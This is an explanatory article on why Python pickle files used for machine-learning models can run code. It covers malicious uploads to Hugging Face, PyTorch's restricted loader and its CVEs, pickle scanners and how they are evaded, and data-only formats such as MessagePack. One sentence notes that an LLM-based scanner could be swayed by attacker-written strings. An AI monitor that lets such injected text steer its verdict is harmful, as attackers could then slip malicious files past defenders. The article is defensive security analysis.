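# Replacing Pickle in Machine Learning: MessagePack, Protocol Buffers and Safetensors

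## How loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in serialisation format. Serialisation turns objects in a program's memory into bytes that the program can write to disk or send to another machine, and deserialisation rebuilds the objects from those bytes. A pickle is a short program that runs when the file is loaded, whereas most serialisation formats describe data. One pickle instruction imports a function by name and another calls it, so whoever writes a pickle file can choose what code runs on the computer of anyone who loads it.

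This matters for machine learning because researchers have often published trained models as pickle files, which strangers then download. Engineers have since tried restricting what a pickle can do, storing models in general-purpose data formats such as MessagePack and Protocol Buffers, and designing a new format, safetensors, that holds only arrays of numbers and a short text header. Each approach loses some of pickle's features.

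### What a model file has to hold

A trained neural network consists mostly of numbers stored in tensors. A tensor is an array with a shape, such as two rows by two columns, and a dtype, the type of its elements, such as F32 for 32-bit floating point. Each tensor also needs a name so that the program can put it back in the right layer. PyTorch, the main library for building such models, keeps the names and tensors in a dictionary called a state dict. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) shows the state dict of a two-layer network, which has four entries: l0.weight, l0.bias, l1.weight and l1.bias.

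A checkpoint is a saved file of a model's weights. Some checkpoints also hold the state of the training run, such as the step number and the optimiser's running averages, so an interrupted run can resume where it stopped.

Take the smallest case worth writing out: one 2×2 tensor of dtype F32, named "w", with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each value takes four bytes, so the data come to 16 bytes. On an ordinary machine, which puts the least significant byte first, they are:

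```
00 00 80 3f   00 00 00 40   00 00 40 40   00 00 80 40
```

Besides these bytes a file has to record the name, the shape and the dtype. Nothing on that list calls for a program.

Python projects used pickle anyway, mainly because it came with Python and worked on almost anything. A developer can save a dictionary, a tensor or a whole model object to a file with one call. In the forum thread *Is new serialization format documented?*, one of PyTorch's developers explained the choice by comparing PyTorch with the older Torch library for Lua, which had its own serialisation code written from scratch. Using pickle gave PyTorch a robust method that followed Python's standards, but it also meant less control over the format and files that Lua could not read.

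People also share trained models. According to *Never a dill moment* (2021), a warning about pickled models from the security firm Trail of Bits, they regard a model as a free by-product that they can give away while keeping the training data and algorithms private. Sites for exchanging models developed around this sharing, and some libraries downloaded models automatically.

### The pickle machine

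Python includes a small virtual machine used only to run pickles. The fullest description of it is a long set of comments in Python's source code, and the Android Open Source Project hosts a copy of that code. The machine has a stack, where instructions push and pop objects, and a memo, a numbered list that stores objects for later use. Each instruction, called an opcode, is a single byte, sometimes followed by an argument. The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It runs each opcode once, in order, until it reaches STOP, then returns the object on top of the stack.

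Most opcodes build plain values. BININT1 pushes a small integer, SHORT_BINUNICODE pushes a string, and EMPTY_DICT pushes an empty dictionary. SETITEM pops a key and a value and stores them in the dictionary underneath. If a list contains the same object twice, the pickle builds that object once and fetches it from the memo the second time, so the loaded list doesn't contain two separate copies. The memo also lets a list contain itself.

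With only these opcodes, pickle would be an ordinary data format, but it couldn't save an instance of a class defined in a library, because the machine has dedicated opcodes only for Python's built-in types. It handles everything else with a few opcodes that operate on callables, which are Python functions or classes that a program can invoke by name.

| Opcode | What it does |
|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Reads a module name and an object name from the file, imports the module if necessary, and pushes the object |
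| STACK_GLOBAL | Does the same, but pops the two names from the stack |
| REDUCE | Pops a callable and a tuple of arguments, calls the one with the other, and pushes the result |
| NEWOBJ | Pops a class and a tuple of arguments, calls the class's `__new__` method, and pushes the new instance |
| BUILD | Pops a saved state and applies it to the object below, through the object's `__setstate__` method if it has one and otherwise by setting its attributes |

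REDUCE calls any Python function that the machine has put on the stack. The comments in the source list "no function calls" among the machine's limits, but that is true only in the sense that a pickle cannot define a subroutine and jump to it.

By default, GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL can fetch any name. According to Python's official *pickle* documentation, the unpickler imports whatever class or function the data name. Importing a module for the first time runs its top-level code, so even an import without a call can have effects, though only through code already on the machine.

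Pickle stores a function as a name, never as code, but this does not stop a file from running an attacker's code. *Pickle Scanning*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation, explains that Python's built-in functions `exec` and `eval` run source code given to them as a string, and any pickle can hold a string. A file can therefore carry code as text and name the built-in function that runs it. This gives the attacker arbitrary code execution, the ability to run whatever they like on the victim's machine.

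### A pickle that prints a word

The callable gets into the file through a method named `__reduce__`. When Python pickles an object whose class defines this method, it calls the method and expects a tuple whose first item is a callable and whose second is a tuple of arguments for it. Up to four optional items can follow, for restoring attributes, list items or dictionary entries. Python then writes the callable's name and the arguments into the file, followed by the opcode REDUCE.

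There are good reasons to want this. In Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, the worked example is a tensor class that keeps its weights in a separate file. Its `__reduce__` returns a function that reads weights from disk, together with the file's name, and loading the pickle calls that function to restore the tensor. But Python does not check that the callable has anything to do with the object. This class is just as acceptable:

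```python
class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello",))
```

Pickling an instance of the class produces 45 bytes. The pickle format has six versions, protocols 0 to 5. The bytes below follow protocol 4, the default from Python 3.8 to 3.13. Under protocol 5, the default since Python 3.14, only the version number in these bytes changes.

| Byte | Opcode | Argument | Stack afterwards |
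|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | PROTO | 4 | empty |
| 2 | FRAME | 34 | empty |
| 11 | SHORT_BINUNICODE | 'builtins' | 'builtins' |
| 21 | MEMOIZE | | unchanged |
| 22 | SHORT_BINUNICODE | 'print' | 'builtins', 'print' |
| 29 | MEMOIZE | | unchanged |
| 30 | STACK_GLOBAL | | the function `print` |
| 31 | MEMOIZE | | unchanged |
| 32 | SHORT_BINUNICODE | 'hello' | `print`, 'hello' |
| 39 | MEMOIZE | | unchanged |
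| 40 | TUPLE1 | | `print`, ('hello',) |
| 41 | MEMOIZE | | unchanged |
| 42 | REDUCE | | None |
| 43 | MEMOIZE | | unchanged |
| 44 | STOP | | empty |

PROTO gives the protocol version, and FRAME gives the number of bytes that follow, so that the loader can read them in one go. The MEMOIZE opcodes copy the top of the stack into the memo in case a later instruction needs it, though none does here. Bytes 11 to 29 push the strings "builtins" and "print". At byte 30, STACK_GLOBAL pops both strings, looks up `print` in the module `builtins`, and pushes the function itself. The next opcodes push the string "hello" and wrap it in a tuple of one. At byte 42, REDUCE calls the function with that tuple as its arguments, which prints "hello". Since `print` returns None, REDUCE leaves None on the stack, and the loading program receives it as the result.

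Those bytes don't contain the name `Greeting`. The class was needed only to put `print` and its argument into the file, so the victim's machine doesn't need a copy of it. Loading the file would call any other importable function in the same way.

### Why no check on the result can help

`pickle.loads` returns after it reaches the STOP opcode, and in the example `print` runs two opcodes before that. Checking that the returned object is a dictionary of tensors with the expected names can't prevent the call to `print`, because the call has already happened.

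If a pickle fails to load, the effects of any code it has already run remain. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose pickles broke off shortly after the malicious part. To see how such files behave, its researchers made a pickle that creates a text file on disk, then a second version with one stray opcode just before STOP. Loading the second version caused an error but still created the text file, because the machine executes each opcode as it reads it, without first checking that the whole stream is valid.

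A successful load does not show that a file is safe either. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) prints the disassemblies of two model files side by side. The clean one fetches the model's class, creates an instance with NEWOBJ and begins to fill in its attributes. The other starts with a few extra opcodes that import `exec` and call it on a string, then continues with the same model. In a Hugging Face demonstration, a harmless message appears, and then the program receives exactly the data it expected. This happens because the result of the extra call stays lower on the stack, and STOP takes only the top object.

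Python's `pickletools` module can list the opcodes in a pickle file without executing them. The scanners that model-sharing sites use also inspect pickles without running them, but they can miss malicious code.

Python's developers meant pickle to work this way. *PEP 307* (van Rossum and Peters, 2003), the design document for protocol 2, specifies that unpickling calls the stored function with the stored arguments. It also removed a safety check that it described as giving "a false sense of security". Up to Python 2.2, the unpickler refused to call a function or constructor unless its author had marked it as safe or entered it in a global registry. Nobody had done the audit needed to show that this check worked, and bugs in the 2.2 module made it easy to bypass. Van Rossum and Peters thought it better for people to know that a protocol is insecure than to trust one whose implementation nobody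 had examined thoroughly.

A loader that runs the code in a malicious pickle is therefore following its specification, which makes the problem harder to fix than an ordinary parser bug. A developer can patch a buffer overflow without breaking valid files, but removing the REDUCE opcode would break every legitimate file that uses it.

Warnings about unpickling untrusted data date back as far as the removed check. *3.14.6 Security*, a section of the Python 2.2 manual, advised against unpickling strings of dubious origin, such as those read from a network socket. The same case arises in today's inference servers. The current documentation has a warning near the top and offers two remedies. One is to sign the data, which shows that nobody has altered a file since a known party made it. Signing works between two machines with the same owner, but it does little for someone who downloads a model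 from a stranger, because a stranger can sign a malicious file as easily as a good one.

The other remedy is to use a data-only format such as JSON, the common text format for lists, strings, numbers and dictionaries. Reading untrusted JSON does not by itself let anyone run code, because the JSON specification has no instruction for importing or calling code. A JSON parser could still have an exploitable flaw, but the parser's maintainers can repair it.

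Researchers disagree about whether NumPy's array format is vulnerable to code injection. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) sorts 15 model formats by whether an attacker can inject code. It marks pickle and its relatives joblib, dill and cloudpickle as vulnerable, and JSON, MessagePack, safetensors and NumPy's array files as not vulnerable. Casey and colleagues classify NumPy's format as vulnerable. A NumPy file normally holds raw numbers, but the format also allows arrays of arbitrary Python objects, which NumPy stores as pickles. Current versions of NumPy do not load those arrays unless the caller asks for them, so whether loading a NumPy file can run code depends on that setting.

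### Inside a PyTorch checkpoint

PyTorch does not put a model's numbers into the pickle itself. Since version 1.6, `torch.save` has by default written an uncompressed zip archive. For the tensor "w", saved in a dictionary under that name, the main entries are these:

| Entry | Content for "w" |
|---|---|
| data.pkl | the pickle program that builds the dictionary and the tensor |
| byteorder | the word "little" |
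| data/0 | the 16 bytes of the four values |
| version | a version number for the format |

The split comes from how PyTorch represents tensors. PyTorch keeps the numbers in a storage, a flat block of memory. A tensor is a view of a storage, defined by a starting offset, a shape, and strides, which give the number of elements to move forward to reach the next row or column. Two tensors can share a storage. In PyTorch's example, one tensor holds the numbers 1 to 9 and a second is a view of the even ones. The saved file contains a single storage, and after loading, doubling the even numbers still changes the first tensor.

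Saving a five-element slice of a 999-element tensor writes all 999 values to the file, unless the user first copies the slice into a new tensor.

Each storage becomes a separate entry under data/, and PyTorch pads the archive so that every entry begins at a multiple of 64 bytes. To connect the pickle with the storages it uses a feature for referring to objects outside the pickle. The opcode BINPERSID pops an identifier from the stack and passes it to a method called `persistent_load`, which Python leaves to each application to write. PyTorch's version finds the right entry in the archive and pushes a storage object. Without the memo opcodes, the program in data.pkl for "w" reads as follows:

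```
PROTO 2
EMPTY_DICT
BINUNICODE 'w'
GLOBAL 'torch._utils _rebuild_tensor_v2'
MARK
    MARK
        BINUNICODE 'storage'
        GLOBAL 'torch FloatStorage'
        BINUNICODE '0'
        BINUNICODE 'cpu'
        BININT1 4
    TUPLE
    BINPERSID
    BININT1 0
    BININT1 2
    BININT1 2
    TUPLE2
    BININT1 2
    BININT1 1
    TUPLE2
    NEWFALSE
    GLOBAL 'collections OrderedDict'
    EMPTY_TUPLE
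    REDUCE
TUPLE
REDUCE
SETITEM
STOP
```

The inner tuple is the identifier of a storage on the CPU that holds four 32-bit floats and is entry 0 in the archive. It is followed by the offset 0, the shape (2, 2), the strides (2, 1), a flag for whether training should adjust this tensor, and an empty ordered dictionary, which the program makes by calling its class with no arguments. The last REDUCE passes all of this to `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, an internal PyTorch function that returns the finished tensor, and SETITEM stores it under "w".

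So loading a checkpoint with four numbers takes three imports and two calls, all of them legitimate. A loader that refused all imports and calls would be safe but couldn't open any PyTorch checkpoint, which is why PyTorch's restricted loader has to work from a list of permitted names. Keeping the tensor bytes in separate entries does not remove the danger either. Those bytes are inert and make up nearly all of a large model's file, but PyTorch has to run data.pkl to interpret them, so an attacker needs to alter only that small entry.

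The listing also shows that the program ordinarily contributes little. Apart from the PyTorch function names, it contains only a name, a dtype, a shape and a location in the file, which a table could hold.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face

People have uploaded pickles of this kind to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Zhao and colleagues counted 752,269 models there in July 2024, compared with 41,346 on the next largest site. They built a detection pipeline with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and ran it for more than three months on the company's internal mirror of Hugging Face. Among more than 705,000 models, it found 91 malicious ones, about one in 7,700, though it may have missed others. Some of the 91 stole credentials from web browsers, and some collected information about the system. Others opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's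 machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

The best-described case is in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, by the software security company JFrog. A new user, baller423, had uploaded a PyTorch model called goober2. Its pickle used `__reduce__` to run a script that checked the operating system and then opened a reverse shell to a fixed address. The address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a near-copy of the model under another account had a page telling people not to download it. JFrog suspected from these details that researchers were behind the files.

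JFrog also connected an isolated decoy machine containing fake secrets to the attacker's server. The connection lasted a day, but nobody typed a command. The backdoor was real, but it remains unclear whether anyone meant to use it. Users reported another model from the second account as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it.

JFrog counted around 100 models and said it included only files with real, harmful payloads. But it also wrote that most of the "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bug-bounty hunters to show that code execution was possible, such as a model that opens the calculator on a Mac. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the number of files that people uploaded to harm others may be much smaller than either headline count.

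The security company Rapid7 found PyTorch files on Hugging Face that ran shell commands when loaded. The commands downloaded and started remote access trojans, programs that give an outsider lasting control of a computer. One trojan connected to a control server whose location was hidden with Cloudflare Tunnel, which suggests it was meant for a real attack rather than a demonstration.

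## PyTorch's weights-only loader and the attempts to make pickle safe

Replacing pickle means converting existing files and giving up whatever the new format cannot store. Some libraries save whole model objects of their own classes, which a format for plain arrays cannot store. Pickle also remains in use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a new pickle scanner, found it in 9.3% of the popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. Several groups have therefore tried to keep the format and limit what a file can do.

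This is plausible because harmless model files call very few functions. The checkpoint for "w" imports three names and calls two of them. Kellas and colleagues traced 252 ordinary models from 16 libraries, and models from twelve of those libraries imported only three to five different names and called two. A malicious file has to call a function unrelated to rebuilding a model.

A defender can restrict the callables a pickle file may use with an allowlist, which blocks everything not named on it, or a denylist, which blocks only the callables known to be dangerous. An incomplete allowlist is safer than an incomplete denylist because it stops some harmless files from loading rather than letting harmful ones run.

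### What the weights-only loader permits

PyTorch 1.13 introduced the restricted loader as an option of `torch.load` called `weights_only`. The commit message, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, lists the types a file could then contain: None, integers, Booleans, strings, floats, lists, tuples, dictionaries, and PyTorch's own types for tensors, parameters, storages and shapes. The option was off unless the caller or an environment variable switched it on.

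The loader is a separate implementation of the pickle machine, found in *_weights_only_unpickler.py* in PyTorch 2.6. When it reads the opcode GLOBAL, it looks the name up in a dictionary of functions and classes that PyTorch has already loaded, rather than importing anything, and stops with an error if the name is missing. The dictionary holds PyTorch's dtypes, its tensor and storage classes, a dozen functions for rebuilding tensors, and a few ordinary Python types such as `OrderedDict`, `set` and `bytearray`.

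The loader also checks the opcodes that act on callables. It lets REDUCE call a function only if the function is on the allowlist, applies the same test to classes for NEWOBJ, and lets BUILD set the state only of objects whose types are on the list. BINPERSID, which refers to data outside the pickle, can fetch only tensor storages. The loader doesn't implement many other opcodes, including STACK_GLOBAL, and stops when it encounters one.

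The checkpoint for "w" loads under these rules because `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, `FloatStorage` and `OrderedDict` are all on the list. The 45-byte pickle that prints "hello" fails at its second opcode, FRAME, which this machine does not support. If it were rewritten in protocol 2, the `torch.save` default, it would fail at the name `print` instead.

### From an option to the default

Users can add names to the list with `add_safe_globals`, which keeps them there until the program ends or clears the list, or with `safe_globals`, which keeps them there only for one block of code. The loader blocks four modules that give access to the operating system or the interpreter (`os`, `posix`, `nt` and `sys`), whatever the user adds.

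Adding a function to the allowlist means trusting it with any arguments a file supplies. Some image-recognition models, for instance, need Python's built-in `getattr`, which fetches an attribute of any object by name. If a user permits it for those models, any file can use it to reach unlisted objects through permitted ones.

To help users decide what to allow, PyTorch provides a function that lists which names in a checkpoint the loader would reject, without running the file. The function can miss types that are created only during loading. PyTorch gives the example of NumPy's dtypes. A user who permits every listed name may still get an error about another class, whose name changed in NumPy 1.25.

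From version 2.4, PyTorch warned that the restricted loader would become the default. The security company Checkmarx wrote in *Free Hugs*, its series on the risks of Hugging Face, that the change would probably break existing code and that maintainers would then have to adapt or turn the protection off. PyTorch changed the default in version 2.6. A caller can still set `weights_only=False`, and an environment variable does the same for calls that leave the setting out. PyTorch's documentation recommends `weights_only=False` for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object.

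### Harmless models that the loader rejects

Kellas and colleagues measured how often the loader's default list is too short. They took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle models, extracted the callables from each file with Fickling, an analysis tool from Trail of Bits, and compared them with the list. Downloading or tracing failed for 74 repositories. Of the other 1,426 repositories, 219 (15.4%) held at least one model that the loader would reject. Those 219 had a combined 79.6 million downloads in a month.

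Only 36 callables caused all of these rejections, and many of them come from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. Adding all 36 to the default list would mean trusting code from other libraries, which PyTorch's developers don't control. A comment in the loader's source gives this as the reason for leaving NumPy's functions out.

As Checkmarx had predicted, some maintainers turned the restricted loader off. The language-processing library flair does this in its loading function because its models need callables outside the loader's allowlist. One flair model for recognising names in English text had more than a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner marked some of the model's imports as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues had to read through its operations and the library's source code to establish that it was harmless, which few users would do for every model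 they download.

### Two flaws in the loader

The restricted loader has had two serious vulnerabilities since its introduction. The earlier one, CVE-2025-32434, let a file run commands even when the caller had set `weights_only=True`. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and all earlier versions, and 2.6.0 fixed it, according to *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting torch package* (2025) credits Ji'an Zhou with the discovery and notes that PyTorch had documented the setting as secure.

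The fault was in PyTorch's fallback code for opening an old format that used tar archives. That code had no restricted mode, so `torch.load` loaded such files unsafely, as a commenter explained on the bug report by Hanwate (2025), *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch*. The fix adds a check that prevents this.

vLLM, a program for serving language models, had fixed a vulnerability of its own by passing `weights_only=True`. According to the advisory in Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357*, this fix did not work on versions of PyTorch before 2.6.0.

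CVE-2026-24747, which became public in January 2026, was a memory-safety flaw that could let a crafted file corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. The 2.6 source code shows part of the cause. The loader checks that APPEND acts on a list, but it does not check that SETITEM, which is supposed to store an entry in a dictionary, acts on a dictionary, so SETITEM acts on whatever object is on the stack. GitHub's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) identifies this gap and also reports that the loader did not verify that a storage held as much data as the pickle declared. In the checkpoint for "w", the pickle declares four elements and the entry data/0 contains the 16 bytes they need, but the loader did not check this. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* gives 2.10.0 as the version with the fix.

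In both cases the list of permitted names was sound. An allowlist controls which functions a file can call, but the file still supplies the arguments, which PyTorch's compiled code uses to read and write memory. The list also does not check the code behind a name. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) demonstrated that it therefore cannot protect a victim who has installed a tampered copy of a permitted library.

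In October 2025, three months before the memory flaw became public, PyTorch's developers added the restricted loader's limitations to its documentation. The loader does not guard against denial of service, such as a file that exhausts the machine's memory. It is designed to prevent memory corruption but may not always do so. A file that loads without error can still cause harm later, for example if a program uses positions from one of its tensors to write outside an array. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, advises people to run untrusted models in a sandbox and describes safetensors as the safest format but the most restricted in what it supports.

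### Scanners

A scanner only warns, and the user decides whether to load the file. Most pickle scanners go through a file's opcodes, collect the names it imports, and check those names against a list. Of the three best-known scanners, ModelScan uses a denylist, Fickling uses an allowlist, and Picklescan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, uses both.

A denylist is incomplete because `exec`, `eval` and `os.system` are only the most obvious dangerous functions. A Python installation with the usual machine-learning libraries contains many thousands of callables, and some of them pass their arguments to `exec` or start another program. Each new library adds more callables to check, and an attacker needs only one dangerous callable that the list omits.

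When Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 84 malicious files, it missed nine. Five used callables missing from its denylist, and three loaded a further payload at run time, which ModelScan did not scan. In the remaining file, ModelScan stopped at the first STOP opcode and missed a payload after it, though an ordinary load would not have reached that payload either. ModelTracer, a research tool that loads a model and monitors its system calls, missed 40 of the 84. It looks for activity such as network connections and newly started programs, but does not flag file reads or writes.

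Scanners can also fail to find the pickle. A model file may wrap it in an archive or compress it, and a scanner that unpacks files differently from PyTorch may never examine the part that PyTorch runs. Qin and colleagues tried seven published examples of this kind, and none of the three scanners could scan any of them. CVE-2025-32434 arose similarly, from a file format that PyTorch's protected code did not handle.

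The scanners also raise false alarms. Qin and colleagues ran them on 706 pickle models that they had confirmed by hand were harmless. Picklescan flagged 177 of the 697 it could read, about a quarter. Fickling flagged almost all of them, because its default list permits only a few built-in names such as `set` and `bool`, while most model files import something from a machine-learning library. ModelScan raised few alarms but could not scan about 30% of the whole test set.

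The Hugging Face site labelled 2,998 of the 8,859 scanned files in the sample "caution" and 21 "unsafe". All 21 were harmless. Most were image-recognition models from the YOLO family, whose files use `getattr` to rebuild the model.

Such error rates matter because malicious models are rare. Zhao and colleagues' pipeline had found about one malicious model in 7,700. If picklescan flagged a quarter of harmless files across the whole site, users would see roughly a thousand or more false alarms for each real one, and would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

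### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

Kellas and colleagues' PickleBall also uses an allowlist, but derives a separate one for each library. A user who loads a flair model knows that the result should be a flair object. The library's source code shows what such an object contains, so PickleBall can work out in advance which callables the object's pickle needs.

PickleBall's analysis starts from the definition of the model's class and keeps a queue of classes to examine. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the callable that the method returns and adds the types of that callable's arguments to the queue. Otherwise, it permits the class and adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue. The analysis ends when the queue is empty.

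In the paper's example of a tensor that keeps its weights in a separate file, a class called `Model` has that `Tensor` as its only attribute. PickleBall first permits `Model`, then finds `Tensor` through the attribute and permits the function that reads the weights. The analysis stops there because the function's only argument is a string, which needs no callable.

The resulting policy has one list of names that a file may import and a shorter list of those it may also call as functions. For the 16 libraries in the evaluation, the import lists had between 767 and 1,816 names and the call lists between 61 and 64. Each model needed far fewer, importing at most 63 names and calling at most 11.

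PickleBall enforces the policy with a replacement for Python's pickle module. Because Python lets programs attach new attributes to objects at any time, the analysis can miss something that a harmless model contains. When a model contains a forbidden import, the loader therefore substitutes an inert stub for the object and raises an error only if something later uses the stub. Twelve flair models, for example, contained leftover training information that the analysis had missed, but they still worked because nothing used it.

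Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models and 84 malicious ones. They took 82 of the malicious models from earlier searches of Hugging Face and wrote the other two to get past scanners. Each of the 16 policies blocked all 84. A benign model counted as a success only if it loaded and gave the same output on a test input as it did with ordinary pickle. By that measure, PickleBall handled 201 of the 252, or 79.8%, and PyTorch's weights-only loader handled 157.

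| Library | Benign models | Different names imported | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 34 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 28 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 63 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 3 to 5 per library | 149 | 149 |

PyTorch's loader accepted every model from twelve libraries and none from the other four. It rejected 37.7% of the test models, compared with 15.4% of repositories in the wider survey, largely because a fifth of the test models came from YOLOv11. PickleBall loaded 46 models from those four libraries but failed on two MeloTTS models that PyTorch's loader accepted, because they load another pickle during use that PickleBall's policy does not cover.

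YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Kellas and colleagues attribute these failures to inconsistent naming. A file may refer to `models.common.Conv` where the policy has `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. Qin and colleagues attribute the YOLOv11 failures to custom or potentially harmful callables such as `getattr`. If naming is the main cause, better engineering could fix most of these failures. If the models need `getattr`, an allowlist must either reject them or permit a function that attackers also use.

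Loading with PickleBall took about 2.62% longer on average (median 1.75%) than loading without it. Both runs used the version of pickle written in Python rather than the faster C version that Python normally uses, so someone switching from ordinary pickle might notice a bigger slowdown. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds and at most 30.

PickleBall needs some manual preparation. Kellas and colleagues had to edit roughly 10 to 100 lines of source code in five of the 16 libraries before their analysis tool could process the code. Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their large test because someone has to supply the library's source code and the name of the model class each time, which they considered impractical for a site with millions of models. Kellas and colleagues suggest that library maintainers could generate the policy with each release and distribute it with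 the library. That would spare users the work, but it depends on maintainers doing it, and flair's maintainers switched off the restricted loader.

Kellas and colleagues also acknowledged that PickleBall does not rule out every attack. A file can still call the permitted functions in an unexpected order or with unexpected arguments, and some combination might do harm. Attackers have long exploited ordinary programs in this way, by stringing together code already in them. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or on PyTorch's allowlist, and left open whether one is possible.

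### Judging how a file uses a callable

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, examines what a file does with a callable as well as the callable's name. DITTO lets PyTorch or another library open the file and find the pickle, so the scanner and loader always use the same location, and intercepts the pickle before it runs. It then works through the opcodes. Wherever the file would import, call or change something outside PyTorch's allowlist, DITTO records the operation without carrying it out. It then discards every step that does not lead to one of these operations. For one malicious model, this reduced 258 recorded steps to the import of `eval` and a call to it with a string of code.

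A large language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash, classifies the remaining steps by whether they look like steps for rebuilding a model. It can therefore accept `getattr` in a YOLO file and still flag it in an attack. On 959 benign and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious file in all three runs and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the benign ones. Qin and colleagues compared DITTO with picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling, but not with PickleBall.

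Their test set includes PickleBall's 336 models. When they rechecked the labels, they found that one of the 84 files labeled malicious was harmless. PickleBall was therefore wrong to block it, which slightly lowers its success rate on benign models, to 201 of 253.

DITTO's results are better than those of the older scanners, but they are still judgements about each file, and 92 malicious examples cannot cover everything an attacker might try. The language model also reads strings written by the attacker, and a carefully worded one might influence its verdict. Checking against a fixed list of names does not carry this risk.

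## MessagePack and the Flax checkpoint

Allowlists, scanners and PickleBall are meant to separate harmless pickle programs from harmful ones. A data-only format avoids the problem, and MessagePack is one of the simplest. Its website describes it as like JSON, "but fast and small". MessagePack stores the same kinds of values as JSON, plus a few more, in binary instead of text. Flax, a neural-network library built on Google's numerical computing library JAX, stored its checkpoints in MessagePack until it began moving to another system in 2023.

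### Type bytes and values

Every MessagePack value begins with a byte that gives its type. The specification, which the Rust project Facet reproduces in its documentation, packs small numbers and short lengths into that same byte. The byte 02 is the integer 2, and a5 begins a string of five bytes. Longer values have a type byte followed by a length of one, two or four bytes. These are the main types, in hexadecimal:

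| First byte | Value |
|---|---|
| 00 to 7f | an integer from 0 to 127, with no further bytes |
| 80 to 8f | a map with up to 15 entries, each a key followed by its value |
| 90 to 9f | an array with up to 15 elements |
| a0 to bf | a string of up to 31 bytes |
| c0, c2, c3 | nil, false, true |
| c4, c5, c6 | binary data, after a length of 1, 2 or 4 bytes |
| c7, c8, c9 | an extension, after a length of 1, 2 or 4 bytes and a type number |
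| ca, cb | a 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point number |

A MessagePack message includes its field names and types, so a program can read it without a schema, which is a previously agreed description of the fields and types a message may contain.

The binary type matters most for tensors. JSON has no type for raw bytes, so a JSON file would have to store the 16 bytes of "w" as text, usually 24 characters of Base64.

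An extension is a type number with a block of bytes. Applications can define the numbers 0 to 127 themselves. MessagePack reserves the negative numbers and has so far defined only −1, for timestamps. A program that reads an unknown number can reject the value, keep the bytes without decoding them, or pass them on. MessagePack has no type code for a function or a class, so a message cannot make the parser call one.

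### The tensor "w" in 50 bytes

MessagePack has no tensor type, so each application has to choose its own layout. An obvious choice is a map from the tensor's name to a second map with its shape, dtype and data:

| Position | Bytes | Meaning | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | map with one entry | 1 |
| 1 | a1 77 | "w" | 2 |
| 3 | 83 | map with three entries | 1 |
| 4 | a5 73 68 61 70 65 | "shape" | 6 |
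| 10 | 92 02 02 | array [2, 2] | 3 |
| 13 | a5 64 74 79 70 65 | "dtype" | 6 |
| 19 | a7 66 6c 6f 61 74 33 32 | "float32" | 8 |
| 27 | a4 64 61 74 61 | "data" | 5 |
| 32 | c4 10 | binary data, 16 bytes long | 2 |
| 34 | 00 00 80 3f … 00 00 80 40 | the values 1, 2, 3, 4 | 16 |

The lengths add up to 50 bytes, of which 16 are the tensor's data and 34 describe it. A tensor with a gigabyte of data would need only a few more bytes of description, to encode its larger length and dimensions.

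The four values could also go into a MessagePack array of floating-point numbers. That would take 21 bytes instead of 18, because each number needs its own type byte, and Python would create a separate object for each one. For a model with billions of weights, this would be far too slow. A binary field avoids this problem, but the parser can't interpret the bytes inside it. MessagePack writes its own numbers with the most significant byte first, while the data of "w" have the least significant byte first, and these 50 bytes don't record that.

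### How Flax stores arrays

Flax first turns a model into nested dictionaries with string keys. A list becomes a dictionary with the keys "0", "1" and so on. Flax then passes the result to Python's MessagePack library, along with a function that encodes the types the library doesn't know. For an array, that function in Flax's source code writes the shape, the dtype's name and the data as a three-element MessagePack array, and wraps the whole in extension type 1. Type 2 holds complex numbers and type 3 single NumPy numbers. In this layout "w" takes 36 bytes:

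```
81                              map with one entry
a1 77                           "w"
c7 1e 01                        extension of 30 bytes, type 1
    93                          array with three elements
    92 02 02                    shape [2, 2]
    a7 66 6c 6f 61 74 33 32     "float32"
    c4 10                       binary data, 16 bytes long
    00 00 80 3f 00 00 00 40
    00 00 40 40 00 00 80 40     the values
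```

Most of the saving comes from dropping the words "shape", "dtype" and "data", since Flax identifies the items by their order. But type 1 is defined only in Flax's code, so any other MessagePack reader can decode "w" only as an extension containing 30 bytes.

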